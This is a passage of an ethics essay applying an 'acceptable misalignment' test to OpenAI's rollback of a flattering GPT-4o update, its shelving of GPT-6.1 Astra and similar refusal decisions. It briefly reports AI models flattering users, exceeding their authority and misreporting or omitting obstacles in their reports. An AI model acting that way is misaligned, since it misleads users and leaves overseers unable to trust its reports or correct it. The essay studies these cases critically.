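Anyone who withdraws a system for repair has to decide when its successor is good enough. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) propose that developers decide this by asking what kinds of misalignment society could accept, as well as how to reduce it. They argue that developers will never fully align autonomous robots with human values, because people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, values change, and engineers may fail to build them in. They add that even a very closely aligned robot might learn to do something unacceptable.

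The test concerns residual risk, which is the potential for harm that remains after the developers have taken precautions. The risk is acceptable if it is:

1. Limited. There are credible limits to the harm. This depends on how likely and severe it is, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are, how long it would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether small harms could add up.
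2. Justified. The people who impose the risk can defend it publicly, taking into account who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress.
3. Modifiable. People can revise the assessment when circumstances change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that seemed safe until hotter summers made it hot enough to burn children.

The test was written for robots, with its application to language models left for later work, but its three conditions also help explain OpenAI's decisions. The GPT-4o update was easy to reverse, since the rollback took about a day. Its harms were less limited than they looked, because so many people used it. If flattery led one user in 100,000 to make a damaging decision in a given week, that would be 5,000 people out of 500 million. The risk was also hard to justify to users, because OpenAI had not announced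 the update or given them a chance to decide whether to accept it.

GPT-6.1 Astra had problems with all three conditions. When a model exceeds its authority, it weakens the limits on what it can do. If it also misreports its work, the assessment becomes harder to revise, because people rely partly on its reports to find out what went wrong. If outsiders bear some of the harm, a customer's consent cannot justify it.

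The second condition is the most useful for the variant of case B. Van Lier and colleagues cite the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. People may accept a technology because they lack information or realistic alternatives, so their acceptance does not show that the risk is acceptable. A critic could say this about the adults who are content to stay at home, but she would need to show that they lack real alternatives and explain why that makes their acceptance count for less.

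The test is less useful when a system is meant to cause harm. An execution chamber that works perfectly leaves little risk of malfunction, and the app in case B does exactly what guardians want. We could extend "risk" to cover intended harms, but the outcome would then depend entirely on whether the risk is justified, and the two sides already disagree about whether a state can justify execution.

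### Who decides what is acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues would give much of the decision to a group that includes specialists in the field concerned, practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. The group would study where a robot would work and list what could go wrong. It could then approve the deployment, reject it, or ask the developers to reduce the risk first. A rejection need not be permanent, since the robot or the people around it may change. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the process and what laws would enforce it.

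The choice of experts could determine the result. In case B, the people with the most experience of guardianship are guardians and their relatives. A panel of ten guardians might agree on a list of risks that included late replies and lost requests but not a relative's loss of freedom. Adding her to the panel would put her objection on the list, but she would lose a vote ten to one.

Existing rules leave much of the judgment about acceptable risk to whoever applies them. As van Lier and colleagues point out, a widely used framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lets organisations, communities and regulators set their own tolerance for risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not fully specify the principles for that judgment.

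OpenAI set its own bar for GPT-6.1 Astra, tested the model against it and announced the result. It then decided that GPT-6.2 Astra was fit for release. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This comparison does not show whether GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6.1, which OpenAI had shelved. But poor reporting was one reason for shelving GPT-6.1, and two months later OpenAI evidently found some decline in reporting acceptable.

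This may have been a reasonable judgement. OpenAI knows more about its models than anyone else, and the remaining fault may have been much smaller. But the company earns money from releasing them, and the people who bear the risk had no formal say in how much of it was acceptable.

Legislators have less information and take longer, but voters can remove them, and their decisions bind every company. A professional body can understand the work well and discipline its members, but the people its decisions affect may have no vote in it, as prisoners have none in an architects' institute. A single supplier can refuse most quickly. If customers can buy elsewhere, its refusal imposes less on them than a ban would. If it is the only capable supplier, refusing has much the same effect as a ban, and its customers have more reason to demand a say.

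Any of these bodies can have the authority to decide on a deployment and still be wrong about it. If voters repealed the ban on emotion recognition at work, employees would still have the same complaint about the technology.

### If someone worse will do the work

People who refuse to build something often hear that somebody less scrupulous will build it instead. Prospect calls the prison version of this objection "harm reduction". If America will keep people in solitary confinement anyway, an architect who cares about human rights might at least design a less harmful cell.

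Suppose a careful firm's design would cause 60 units of harm and a careless firm's would cause 100. If the careful firm refuses, the careless one takes over with probability p, so the expected harm of refusing is 100p. Refusal does less harm only if p is below 0.6. The objection that a worse firm will take the work assumes that p is close to 1. This is sometimes true, but the work may also become slower or more expensive, or the customer may give up.

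A rule that binds a whole profession can lower p. Suppose five firms could do the work, and each would independently accept it with a probability of 0.5. If one firm alone refuses, the chance that at least one of the other four accepts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. If a professional rule reduces each firm's probability to 0.05, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The architects' ban works this way, though it binds only members. A law can bind everyone in the market, which is one advantage of the EU's approach over a company's own policy.

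The objection can also be self-serving. Each of the five firms may believe the other four are less careful, and accept the work for that reason. The system then gets built even if all five would have preferred that nobody build it. In the dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI did step in, and soon reached its own agreement with the defence department. But OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and placed limits on autonomous weapons, so it is debatable whether the work went to someone worse.

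Prospect argues instead that more humane prisons and less oppressive algorithms still help keep an unjust system going, so refusal should be a first step towards shrinking it. This is persuasive if refusing does help shrink the system. Barabas's team had an alternative to the algorithm it declined to improve, but if an architect refuses to design a cell and does nothing else, the only result may be that a prisoner is held in a worse one.

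Some people would refuse even if p were 1. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. He can have a job in a laboratory that researches them, and if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Under a theory that considers only outcomes, George should accept. Williams thinks such a theory wrongly leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do.

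An engineer could refuse to work on the travel app for this reason, even if another company was certain to build a harsher version. Her reason is a good one for her, but less convincing to a relative who would have had more freedom with the version she refused to build. If her refusal would leave an identifiable person worse off, the engineer should at least ask what that person would want her to do.

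### The cases compared

The table shows whether each account of value could support the decisions, and on what condition. A "repair" includes a delay until a better system is available.

| Decision | Repair or rejection | Preferences | Relativism and conventionalism | Agreement | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Repair | Yes, if informed users would not want flattery | Yes, because it broke OpenAI's published standards | Yes, because users can object to misleading advice | Yes, if flattery harms users |
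| OpenAI retires GPT-4o | Neither, since OpenAI cited low usage | Yes, if many small gains outweigh a few large losses | Yes, if companies customarily retire old products | Probably, with fair notice | Depends on whether the model was good for its users |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Repair | Yes, because users want limits respected and honest reports | Yes, by ordinary norms of honest work | Yes, because users and outsiders can object | Yes, if deception and unauthorised action are wrong |
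| The EU prohibits emotion recognition at work | Mostly rejection | Yes, if employees' informed preferences outweigh employers' | Yes, by appeal to the Union's values | Yes, because employees can object to intrusion by people with power over them | Yes, if the practice is degrading |
| The EU prohibits AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Rejection | Only if the people depicted count and users cannot outvote them | Yes, where society condemns it | Yes, though images of nonexistent children need a further argument | Yes, if making such images is wrong in itself |
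| Anthropic refuses mass domestic surveillance | Rejection | Yes, if people's objections outweigh their wish for security | Yes, by appeal to democratic norms | Yes, if the people watched can reasonably object | Yes, if privacy or freedom matters whatever people think |
| Anthropic refuses fully autonomous weapons | Repair | Yes, if the likely errors outweigh the military benefit | Yes, if military norms require reliable weapons | Yes, because potential victims can object to unreliable weapons | Yes, if the risk to innocent people is unjustified |
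| Architects refuse to design execution spaces | Rejection | Only if prisoners' preferences outweigh the public's | Yes for architects since 2020, but less clearly before | Contested, because defenders say murderers have lost the right to object | Yes, if execution is wrong |
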